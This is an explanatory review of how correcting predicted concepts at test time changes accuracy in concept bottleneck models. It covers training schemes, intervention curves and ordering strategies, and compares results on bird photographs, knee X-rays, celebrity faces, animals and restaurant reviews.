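# Correcting Concept Predictions in Concept Bottleneck Models: How Much Accuracy It Recovers and When It Hurts

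## What does correcting a concept mean, and how is the gain measured?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine learning model that first predicts a list of properties that people have names for, called concepts, from an input, usually an image. It then predicts the label from that list, which is called the bottleneck because the second step receives no other information about the input. A person can read the list and correct it. For example, if the model misses a bone spur on a knee X-ray, a radiologist can enter it by hand, and the model computes a new diagnosis from the corrected list. The literature calls this correction a test-time intervention because it happens after training, when the model receives new inputs.

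Kumar and colleagues used this design for face recognition and Lampert and colleagues used it for animal identification, both in 2009, before it was called a concept bottleneck. Neural networks that predicted labels directly from images soon became more accurate than these early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and presented correction as its main advantage.

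They worked on two tasks. The first is to grade the severity of arthritis on a four-step scale from a knee X-ray, using ten concepts that describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients at risk of the disease. The second is to identify which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB and only six used the knee data, so much of what researchers believe about correction is based on bird photographs.

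### The corrected input

An input $x$ has $k$ true concept values $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ and a true label $y$. The concept predictor $g$ maps the input to predicted concepts, $\hat c = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ maps those to a predicted label, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. In practice $g$ is a large image network and $f$ is small. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as $f$ for the birds.

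A correction picks a set $S$ of concepts, puts the true values there and leaves the model's predictions everywhere else. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write the result case by case:

$$\hat c_i^{(S)} = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ \hat c_i & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

The new prediction is $f(\hat c^{(S)})$, which is the model's ordinary output when $S$ is empty. The correction is full when $S$ contains every concept and partial when it contains only some. Some models also have a residual path, extra unlabelled units that carry information from the image to $f$ alongside the concepts. Verghese and colleagues hold those units fixed while they change the concepts.

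An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the label is positive whenever $2c_1 + c_2 + c_3$ exceeds 2.5. For one image the true concepts are (1, 1, 0), which give a score of 3, so the right label is positive. The concept predictor outputs (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) instead. The score is then 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.4, and the model gets the label wrong. A person who corrects $c_1$ alone replaces 0.2 with 1, the score becomes 2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.0, and the label flips to the right one. With three concepts there are eight possible sets to correct:

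| Corrected concepts | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 | wrong |
| $c_1$ | 3.0 | right |
| $c_2$ | 1.5 | wrong |
| $c_3$ | 1.3 | wrong |
| $c_1, c_2$ | 3.1 | right |
| $c_1, c_3$ | 2.9 | right |
| $c_2, c_3$ | 1.4 | wrong |
| all three | 3.0 | right |

Correcting $c_1$ changes the score most, because $c_1$ has both the largest weight and the largest error. Correcting $c_3$ alone moves the score slightly in the wrong direction, because the error in the predicted 0.1 had pushed the score towards the right answer.

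A correction changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues stress that it is not a claim about what would happen if someone altered the concept in the patient. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Replacing a wrong prediction of swelling with the true value can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is good evidence about the grade.

### Three ways to train the two parts

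In the invented example, $f$ was the true rule. A real label predictor has to learn its rule from data, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Let $L_C$ measure the error on a concept and $L_Y$ the error on the label, where $n$ indexes training examples and $j$ indexes concepts.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, both on true values:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{n,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_n), c_{n,j}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_n L_Y\big(f(c_n), y_n\big)$$

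The label predictor never receives a predicted concept until the model is in use.

Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in exactly the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to its outputs, mistakes included:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_n L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_n)), y_n\big)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once on a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_n \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_n)), y_n\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_n), c_{n,j}\big) \Big]$$

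The concept weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily concept errors count relative to label errors in joint training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, concept errors stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary image classifier with a narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best label accuracy on held-out data while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data.

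Of the three training methods, only independent training fits $f$ to the kind of value a person enters when correcting a concept, so the choice of method affects what a correction achieves.

### What the label predictor receives, and what a correction writes

The true value of a concept is usually 0 or 1, but the concept predictor can pass its estimate to the label predictor in several forms. Hard concepts are rounded to 0 or 1. Soft concepts are probabilities, such as the 0.2 and 0.9 above. Logit concepts are the unbounded scores that a network converts into probabilities. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0.9 to a logit of about 2.2. Soft and logit concepts allow information leakage, meaning that the exact number can contain information about the label that the true concept value doesn't.

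Papers use the labels "hard", "soft" and "logit" differently. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, reserve "hard" for models with independent training and "soft" and "logit" for models with joint training, so each label describes both the encoding and the training method. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, vary the two separately. Comparing "hard" and "soft" models across papers may therefore also mean comparing training methods. Shin, Jo and colleagues also test a compromise between the two encodings, in which they use the predicted probabilities to draw five sets of zeros and ones, then average the five resulting predictions.

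*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a general rule for corrections: change the representation of concept $i$ until the probability that the model computes from it equals the desired value. If the concept is present, this means replacing a soft prediction such as 0.2, or a hard prediction of 0, with 1. The knee model predicts each concept on the same graded scale that the radiologists used, so the true grade can replace the prediction directly.

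A concept's true label can't be copied directly into a logit, because the logit of a probability of exactly 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues, whose sequential and joint bird models pass logits to the label predictor, instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's training values if the concept is truly present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) extends the rule to text concepts with three values, using the 5th percentile for negative, the 50th for unknown and the 95th for positive.

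Percentile rules, whether the original or the three-valued one in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, can change the score of a concept the model already predicted correctly. If the 95th percentile for "black wing" is 3 and the model correctly gives a crow a 5, the correction lowers the score to 3. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives this as one reason why accuracy can fall under percentile replacement even where the prediction already matched the truth.

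The correction procedure varies by model. The main procedure in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a positive offset to the score of every concept that the labels mark as present, instead of overwriting the score. The offset is scaled to the 90th percentile of the positive concept scores. Models with concept embeddings learn two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass on a blend of the two. A correction replaces the blend with just one of these vectors, which keeps whatever else that vector encodes about the image.

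Many of the bird attributes are answers to the same question. "Wing is red" and "wing is black" are separate concepts in the data, but a person who looks at the wing settles both. Koh and colleagues therefore sorted the 112 attributes into 28 groups by name prefix and corrected each group at once, assuming that the helper names the colour rather than answering yes or no for every colour.

### Drawing the curve

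Almost no study has a person correct the model. Researchers instead simulate the person with an oracle, a procedure that looks up the dataset's recorded value for any concept and never makes a mistake or declines to answer. They correct one concept or group of concepts on every test image, measure the error, and repeat until none is left to correct. The intervention curve plots error (or accuracy) against the number of corrections. Researchers usually average it over several training runs and, when the order of corrections is random, over several orders.

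The count on the horizontal axis includes concepts that the model already had right. Correcting one of these changes nothing if the concepts are hard, but if they are soft it still turns a 0.9 into a 1. On the vertical axis, the knee curves show the typical size of the error in the predicted grade and the bird curves show the share of misidentified birds, so the drops in the two are not directly comparable.

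The gain also depends on the order in which concepts are corrected. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected each of the ten concepts alone on held-out data, ranked them by how much each correction helped, and used that order for every image. For the birds, they chose groups of concepts at random, which wastes many corrections on attributes that don't matter for the bird in the image. Shin and colleagues tested orders that adapt to the image, such as starting with the most uncertain concept, the one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In their 2023 results on the bird data, halving the error took 43 single-concept corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty. They also tried ranking concepts by the actual size of the model's error on each, which works very well but requires knowing the correct values in advance, so it can only serve as a benchmark.

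In the invented example, if concepts are corrected in random order, the chance that $c_1$ has been corrected is one third after one correction and two thirds after two. Expected accuracy on that image is therefore 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after zero, one, two and three corrections. If the most uncertain concept is corrected first, $c_1$ goes first because its prediction is 0.2, and accuracy is 0, 1, 1 and 1. A real curve averages these per-image results over thousands of images.

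### Reading it

The left end of the curve is the model's error when no concepts have been corrected. A model that starts with low error has less to recover, so a small gain may be a sign of a good model.

The slope of the curve shows how much accuracy each correction adds. It depends partly on the model and partly on the procedure, because correcting concepts in a different order, or in groups instead of one at a time, changes the same model's curve. Shin and colleagues point to another choice, which is whether to give every image the same number of corrections or to share a fixed total across a batch and spend most of it on the hard cases. The early part of the curve matters most in practice because, as Verghese and colleagues argue, a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

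The right end, or endpoint, is the error after full correction. In a plain bottleneck model, this is the label predictor's error on true concepts, so it doesn't depend on the order of correction, as Parisini and colleagues note. Some error remains if the concept set is incomplete, meaning that even the true values don't determine the label. To separate this unavoidable error from error introduced in training, Parisini and colleagues train a new label predictor of the same type on true concepts and subtract the original model's endpoint accuracy from the new predictor's accuracy. For logit models, the endpoint also depends on the percentile values used in place of true concepts. For models with a residual path, it also depends on the information in the extra units.

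Papers often summarize the curve with one number. The simplest is the gain, which Skirzyński and colleagues define as accuracy after correction minus accuracy before, with a cap on how many concepts the helper may correct. They also subtract the accuracy of a black-box model, which doesn't use concepts, from the accuracy after correction. This comparison is more demanding because a bottleneck model can gain a lot from correction and still be less accurate than the black-box model. Verghese and colleagues measure the change in loss instead, so a positive change counts as intervention harm.

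Espinosa Zarlenga compares models by the area under the accuracy curve, which is larger when gains come early. On the invented example, scaled so that perfect accuracy throughout gives 1, the random order scores 0.50 and the uncertainty order 0.83, although both start at 0 and finish at 1. But a model whose accuracy stayed at 0.75 throughout would score 0.75, more than the random order, without gaining anything from correction. The area alone therefore doesn't distinguish a model that improves with correction from one that was accurate to begin with.

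A curve averaged over correction orders can improve at every step even when the results for some orders get worse before they get better. Verghese and colleagues therefore examined each order they tested separately. On synthetic data with five concepts, they could test all 120 possible orders, but for bird models with 50 concepts they had to sample 512.

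## How much accuracy did correction recover on birds and knee X-rays?

On knee X-rays, correcting two concepts removed about a quarter of the typical grading error. On bird photographs, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after the simulated helper had corrected several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues published both results in 2020, and much of the later work on birds follows their setup.

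### The two datasets

The knee data contain 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients. Each observation is one knee at one visit. Patients came for a first visit and for follow-ups 12, 24, 36 and 48 months later, so the same knee can appear up to five times. Koh and colleagues split the data by patient, so no knee in the test set also appears in the training set. They trained on 21,340 observations, used 3,709 to choose settings and tested on 11,320.

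The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of how severe arthritis looks on an X-ray. Radiologists assign grades from 0 to 4, but Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1 and moved the others down by one, which gave a scale from 0 to 3. They did this because the Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of the detailed findings only for patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in entering zeros for everyone else, and those zeros made most X-rays of grade 0 indistinguishable from those of grade 1.

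Each knee's record has 18 detailed findings. Eight of them (cysts, calcified cartilage and worn-away bone at various sites) were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. They were too rare for a network to learn, and including them made the grade predictions worse. Of the remaining ten, four describe bone spurs, four describe hardening of the bone, and two describe the joint space. Radiologists look at these findings when they assign the overall grade, so the concepts come close to the reasoning behind the label.

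The bird data contain 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The standard split has 5,994 for training, about 30 per species, and 5,794 for testing. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. Their answers were noisy. For example, one person called a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues replaced the individual answers with the majority answer for the species, so all birds of a species have the same recorded attributes, and kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

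### Error before correction

Koh and colleagues compared their three bottleneck models with a standard network of the same design trained to predict only the label. Each number below is an average over several training runs.

| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grades (RMSE) | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
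| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee column gives the root mean square error, or RMSE. With $N$ test X-rays, predicted grades $\hat y_n$ and true grades $y_n$, it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\hat y_n - y_n)^2}$$

An RMSE of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3 means that predictions typically miss by about four tenths of a grade. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one X-ray that is off by two grades counts as much as four that are off by one. A model that graded every X-ray either exactly right or exactly one grade off would have an RMSE of 0.418 if it got 17.5% of them wrong and 0.3 if it got 9% wrong. The real models output fractional grades, so their errors are spread more evenly than this.

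On the knee X-rays, all three bottleneck models have a slightly lower average error than the standard network, although the independent model's results vary enough between runs that its lead may be due to chance. On the birds, the bottleneck models are 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, so the first corrections only make up that loss.

The standard network in the table has the same narrow layer as the bottleneck models. Removing that layer changed its error very little, to 0.443 on the knees and 17.3% on the birds, so the narrow layer alone doesn't explain the loss on the birds. The loss appears when the layer also has to match the attributes. A network that learned the concepts as a side task, without predicting the label from them, had lower errors than the standard one, at 0.425 and 16.2%. But correcting its concept predictions wouldn't change its label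 prediction.

### What correction recovered in 2020

In the X-ray experiment of Koh and colleagues, correcting the first two of ten findings cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This reduced the squared error, which the network minimises in training, by almost half. The drop in RMSE was also about five times as large as the difference between the sequential bottleneck model and the standard network before any correction.

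The result made Koh and colleagues hopeful that a radiologist and a model could work well together. Most of the concept values in the dataset come from a single reader, whereas two readers graded each X-ray and a third settled the more serious disagreements. Other researchers had found that similar networks agree with the settled grade about as well as a single radiologist does. One radiologist correcting the model might therefore do better than either alone, though Koh and colleagues say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

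Accuracy before correction was a poor guide to how much correction helped. Most of the knee experiments used a small three-layer network as the label predictor. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, the errors before correction stayed about the same, but corrections recovered less. This happened even in the independent model, which should be the best prepared for corrected concepts. A linear layer adds up fixed contributions, so raising the bone spur grade by one always moves the prediction by the same amount, whatever the other findings are. A network with several layers can make the effect of a spur depend on whether the joint space is narrow. That difference may be part of the reason, but Koh and colleagues write that they don't know why the linear version did worse.

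Koh and colleagues corrected the 28 groups of bird attributes in random order because they had no held-out photographs left to rank the groups. After choosing their settings, they had retrained the bird models on all the photographs outside the test set, as is common for this dataset. Correction improved accuracy substantially, but the large gain came only after several groups had been corrected. On both datasets, the independent model had the lowest error after full correction. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, since real people would make mistakes in naming attributes and real birds of one species don't all look alike.

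### The cost of one wrong attribute

In 2023, Shin and colleagues used the same kind of network on the bird task and grouped the test photographs by how many attributes the model got wrong. One wrong attribute raised the share of misidentified birds by about 25 percentage points, and the error kept rising quickly with further mistakes. When they corrected every attribute, the error fell to 0%.

Both numbers follow from how the attributes were prepared. Every bird of a species has the same recorded values for the 112 yes-or-no attributes, so a label predictor that receives all the correct values only has to match them to a species. Similar species have similar values, so one wrong value can make a bird match another species better. The 0% depends on these shared values. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), classifiers that learned from the attributes marked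 on each individual photograph identified only about 37% of the birds.

The independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues got only 3.4% of the attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes that is an average of nearly four mistakes per photograph. If these were spread evenly, almost every photograph would contain several, and given how much one mistake lowers accuracy, the models would misidentify far more than the 24% of birds in the table. The mistakes are therefore probably concentrated in a minority of difficult photographs, while many others have none. That would explain why Shin and colleagues found that, for the same total number of corrections, sharing them across a batch of photographs and using most on the uncertain cases worked at least as well as giving each photograph an equal number, and usually better.

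### Why the order matters

A random order takes much longer to reach the concepts that matter with 28 attribute groups than with the three concepts in the invented example. Suppose two groups are wrong for a photograph and the model names the right species only when both have been corrected. After 7 groups in random order, the chance that both have been corrected is 7/28 × 6/27, or about 6%. It is 24% after 14 groups and 56% after 21. Accuracy on such photographs therefore barely rises over the first quarter of the curve, which fits the slow start that Koh and colleagues found. An order that puts the two wrong groups first would fix the prediction after two corrections.

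The concepts a model is most uncertain about are likely to be the ones it predicted wrongly. Shin and colleagues found that 20 corrections in random order lowered the bird error by less than 4 percentage points, while 20 corrections in order of uncertainty lowered it by more than 16. According to the annotation times in the dataset, a person needs about 0.7 seconds per attribute. Halving the error takes 43 corrections in random order, or roughly 30 seconds per photograph, and 12 in order of uncertainty, or about 8 seconds.

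Correcting in order of uncertainty helps less when the helper corrects whole groups. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty, about a third fewer. Shin and colleagues ranked each group by the average uncertainty of its attributes, and they suspect that averaging hides a single doubtful attribute among several confident ones. The ratio of 43 to 12 applies to a helper who answers one yes-or-no question at a time, whereas Koh and colleagues imagined one who corrects a whole group at once, for example by naming the wing colour.

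Uncertainty has a weakness as a guide, because a model can be confident and wrong. On synthetic data with very noisy inputs, where the concept predictor was poor, ranking by uncertainty did worse than other informed orders. One of those alternatives asks how much the label prediction would move. For each concept, the procedure computes the label prediction with the concept set to 0 and again with it set to 1, measures how far each result lies from the current prediction, and averages the two distances, weighted by the predicted probability of each value:

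$$s_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The helper starts with the concept that has the highest score $s_i$. For 112 attributes this takes 226 runs of the label predictor, but each run lasts about 0.03 milliseconds in the bird model, so the total is negligible next to the time a person spends looking at the photograph. However, the method tends to pick attributes that take people longer to judge.

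### The bird curve in later work

The tests in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* come closest to a repeat of the 2020 experiment. They use joint training with the same image network, Inception-v3, and the same concept weight, and the model identifies 79.8% of the birds before correction, against 80.1% in 2020. The researchers reused code and some trained models from the original study, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent repeat would give. They replaced the linear label predictor with 30 small decision trees trained to imitate it, using concepts rounded to 0 or 1. Each tree tests at most three concepts in a row, and the helper corrects the concepts on one tree path at a time, starting with the path whose contribution varies most across the 200 species.

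The trees start at 75.9% accuracy, below the linear layer, and overtake it after the helper has corrected three paths, which is at most nine concepts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the better order, because the two versions also receive different corrections. The tree version receives zeros and ones, while the linear version receives percentile values.

The same study corrected concepts on TravelingBirds, a harder variant of the data that Koh and colleagues made by cutting the birds out and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each species appears against one kind of place in training and a different kind at test time, so a network that relies on the background does badly. In 2020, the standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. The joint model in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* has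 the same error rate before correction as the 2020 joint model. The version with trees needed 7 corrected paths to reach the accuracy that the linear version reached after 30 corrections.

Newer image networks raise accuracy before correction much more. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, built sequential bottleneck models on two networks. The model built on ResNet-101, a widely used network from 2016, identified 65% of the birds. The model built on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, identified 86%. Better concept predictions leave fewer errors for a person to correct, and Ghosh and colleagues accordingly found relatively larger gains from correction in the ResNet models.

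Their own model, which isn't a plain bottleneck, also improved with correction. A selector sends each photograph to one of six small rule-based label predictors, and the last two in the sequence receive the hardest cases. Correcting 20 concepts on those hard cases raised accuracy from 91% to 96%, which removed more than half of the errors. The 91% covers only the 95% of photographs that the six predictors handle.

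Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, retrained seven versions of the bottleneck model on the birds and got between 63.9% and 76.1% accuracy before correction, compared with 91.9% for their black-box network. Adding a training penalty that limits how much information about the image passes through the concepts raised the best result to 77.8%, and they report that it also made corrections more effective. The table compares bottleneck models with black-box networks from the same studies, all before correction.

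| Study | Bottleneck model | Bottleneck accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, 2020 | joint, Inception-v3 | 80.1% | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2023 | sequential, ResNet-101 | 65% | 88% | 23 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2023 | sequential, vision transformer | 86% | 92% | 6 |
| Galliamov and colleagues, 2026 | joint, soft concepts | 70.8% | 91.9% | 21.1 |
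| Galliamov and colleagues, 2026 | concepts predicted one after another | 76.1% | 91.9% | 15.8 |

Black-box networks have gained about nine points on this task since 2020, while the bottleneck models in the table have mostly stayed below the 2020 figure. Correction therefore has more errors to fix than in 2020, but it also has to recover more accuracy for the corrected model to match a black-box network, which needs no correction.

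Exact figures for accuracy after correction are rarer, because most papers show only the curve. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, accuracy on the full bird test set rose from 76.5% to 83.2% when the procedure boosted every concept that the labels mark as present. The boost fixed 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong, so 388 more photographs were classified correctly overall. When a control run applied the same number of boosts to mismatched concepts, accuracy fell to 53.5%, so the gain depends on boosting the right ones.

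The remaining error of 16.8% is far above the 0% that Shin and colleagues reached by correcting every concept. Part of the reason may be that the procedure never lowers a score, so a wrongly predicted red wing stays in the list. A different edit in the same work removes a wrong concept by setting its contribution to zero, but only for individual examples.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, and the helper corrects it by adding one phrase. On the 20 species that the model misidentified most often, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This isn't comparable with a normal correction, because the added phrase is the top-ranked concept of the true species. The helper would have to know the species to choose it, whereas a person can correct a wing colour just by looking at the bird.

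Some recent models try to get more out of each correction by letting it spread to related concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of breast colour and underparts colour, which usually go together in birds. In an ordinary bottleneck model a person has to correct both. Their model, which extends a 2024 design, instead predicts the concept logits jointly as a multivariate normal distribution, with a covariance for each pair. When a person sets logit 1 to a new value $z_1$, the expected value of logit 2 moves from $\mu_2$ to

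$$\mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(z_1 - \mu_1)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the predicted value of logit 1, $\Sigma_{11}$ its variance and $\Sigma_{12}$ the covariance of the two. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a logit of −1 for both concepts, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3. If a person corrects the breast colour to 2, the underparts logit rises by 3/4 × 3 = 2.25, to 1.25. Its probability goes from 27% to 78% without anyone having looked at the underparts.

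Marcou and colleagues apply the same rule to the unlabelled units of a residual path. In most earlier models, correcting a concept leaves these units unchanged. They tested their model on the 112 bird attributes and on a reduced set of 22, with corrections in random order as in 2020. They report that it is more accurate than competing models when the concept set is incomplete, and that corrections remain effective.

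## How large are the gains on faces, animals, medical images, text and large image sets?

Correction also raises accuracy on most tasks other than the bird and knee ones, but the size of the gain varies widely and depends heavily on how researchers built each task. Many studies publish their intervention curves only as plots, so for faces, animals and restaurant reviews the text gives only the direction of the change and how the models rank. Exact figures exist for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and for a few smaller image sets.

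### Faces

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities and records 40 yes-or-no attributes for each, such as whether the person is smiling. These attributes don't determine a natural label the way markings identify a bird species, so researchers have to construct one. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) used the eight attributes closest to an even split between yes and no and read them as an eight-digit binary number, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible labels. For example, a face with the values 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 becomes 10110010, or 178. The model's concept list contains only the first six attributes. The researchers withheld the other two to imitate a real task in which nobody has recorded everything that matters.

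The two missing attributes limit what correction can achieve. For the example face, a person who corrects all six concepts settles the first six digits, 101100, and leaves four possible labels, 176 to 179. A label predictor that receives only the six true values can do no better than choose the most common of the four. Its best possible accuracy after full correction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_{a_7,\,a_8} P(a_7, a_8 \mid c_1, \dots, c_6)\Big]$$

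where $a_7$ and $a_8$ are the withheld attributes. This is at least 25%, because the likeliest of four options always has a probability of at least one quarter. It is higher if the six known attributes help to predict the other two.

The face models have low accuracy before correction. The researchers kept only every twelfth photograph, which left about 46 training photographs per label, and shrank each one to 64 by 64 pixels. A black-box network predicted 26.8% of labels correctly, a bottleneck model with hard concepts 24.2%, one with soft concepts 25.1% and one with concept embeddings 30.6%. Random guessing would score 0.4%. A prediction counts as right only if all eight digits are right. A model that got each of the six listed attributes right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right for only 38% of faces. Correction therefore has many mistakes to fix, though it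 can't supply the last two digits.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected the face attributes in random order and averaged over five training runs. Plain soft-concept models trained independently or sequentially improved only mildly, while the model with concept embeddings gained much more and ended far more accurate. On the birds, where the 112 attributes do determine the species, most of the soft-concept models responded better to corrections than the embedding model did.

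The embedding model does well on faces because its vectors contain more than the six attributes. For each concept, the network computes a 16-number "present" vector and a 16-number "absent" vector from the photograph. The vector that a correction selects still differs from face to face, so it can contain information about the withheld attributes. The accuracy after full correction is therefore not what the six true values alone would give.

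Extra capacity doesn't make corrections more effective if they can't change it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a model with a residual path and gave it the same total width as the embedding model. For the faces, that is 96 numbers, of which six are concepts and 90 are unlabelled. Its accuracy before corrections was 30.2%, almost level with the embedding model, but correcting its concepts had little effect on either faces or birds. Correcting all six face concepts changes only six of the 96 numbers that its label predictor receives, whereas correcting a single concept in the embedding model changes 16.

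Part of the embedding model's gain comes from training its label predictor on some corrected concepts. The true value replaced each predicted probability a quarter of the time. Without this step, the same model gained much less from correction. The step hurt plain soft-concept models on the faces and helped them slightly on the birds.

The researchers also entered wrong values on purpose, because people make mistakes when they correct a model. The plain models lost accuracy quickly. The embedding model tolerated a few errors before its accuracy fell, and the model with the residual path barely changed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the wrong vector still carries useful information about the image.

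That dependence on the image becomes a weakness when the image is poor. *V-CEM* (2025) tests this by adding increasing amounts of noise to the input and then correcting the wrong concepts, on CelebA and on sets of digits and written reviews. Standard embedding models responded less to correction on these noisy inputs. A plain model sets a corrected concept to exactly 1 however bad the photograph is, whereas an embedding model uses a vector computed from the same noisy photograph. A variant whose vectors for each concept cluster more tightly kept its response to correction and was about as accurate as the standard version on clean inputs.

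### Animals, and the response to wrong values

Animals with Attributes 2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a list of attributes for each kind. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) compares three models on this dataset, CUB and CelebA. The first is a plain bottleneck model, the second uses concept embeddings, and the third, called LDCBM, is a plain bottleneck model with an extra training penalty.

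The penalty acts on the filters of the image network, the units that each respond to a visual pattern. It pushes them into groups that are active together. Huang and colleagues wanted each concept to rest on one clean group of filters, and they measured this in two parts. Coherence is high when the filters in a group all respond most to the same concept. Coverage is high when the filters relevant to a concept sit in a single group instead of being scattered. The integrity score is the geometric mean of the two:

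$$\text{integrity} = \sqrt{\text{coherence} \times \text{coverage}}$$

On the birds, the embedding model has a coherence of 0.759 but a coverage of only 0.172, which gives an integrity score of 0.36. The table shows accuracy before correction, with the integrity score in brackets.

| Dataset | Plain model | Concept embeddings | LDCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 65.3% (0.50) | 68.8% (0.36) | 68.7% (0.62) |
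| Faces (CelebA) | 51.2% (0.34) | 53.2% (0.37) | 53.2% (0.40) |
| Animals | 75.4% (0.41) | 77.4% (0.35) | 75.9% (0.44) |

Huang and colleagues' face models start at about twice the accuracy of those from 2022, even though they use a smaller image network. The labels or the training photographs probably differ, so the two sets of face results aren't directly comparable.

When Huang and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true values, accuracy on the birds rose most in the plain model, almost as much in LDCBM and least in the embedding model. When they replaced every concept with a wrong value, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the embedding model. They describe the results on animals and faces as similar. They conclude that models with higher integrity gain more from correct values and lose more from wrong ones, because their label predictors receive less information that corrections can't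 change.

Huang and colleagues' results only partly support this claim. LDCBM has the highest integrity on all three datasets, yet its gain from true concept values only approaches that of the plain model, which has the lowest integrity of the three models on the faces. The comparison between LDCBM and the embedding model fits the claim better, but each curve comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues call the link an association, not a proven cause.

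The two groups also disagree about whether a model should lose accuracy when a helper enters wrong concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count their model's small loss as a strength. Huang and colleagues count a large loss as a good sign because it means that the label depends on the concepts. Both views are reasonable, since a doctor who sometimes mistypes a finding would prefer the first model, while an auditor who wants to know what drives a decision would prefer the second. A model that ignores wrong values may also ignore correct ones, as the model with the residual path did.

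### Medical images

The clearest medical result still comes from Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray experiment, but correction is well suited to that task because the concepts are a short list of graded findings that radiologists use to assign the label. Other medical tasks lack some of these features, and correction raised the error on one collection of skin-disease images.

### Restaurant reviews

For text, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* mainly tests on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labelled with the reviewer's overall sentiment on a scale that runs up to five. The concepts given to the helper are aspects such as food, service and ambiance, each marked positive, negative or unknown. In one illustration, a negative value for service lowers the predicted sentiment of a favourable review from the highest level to the second highest.

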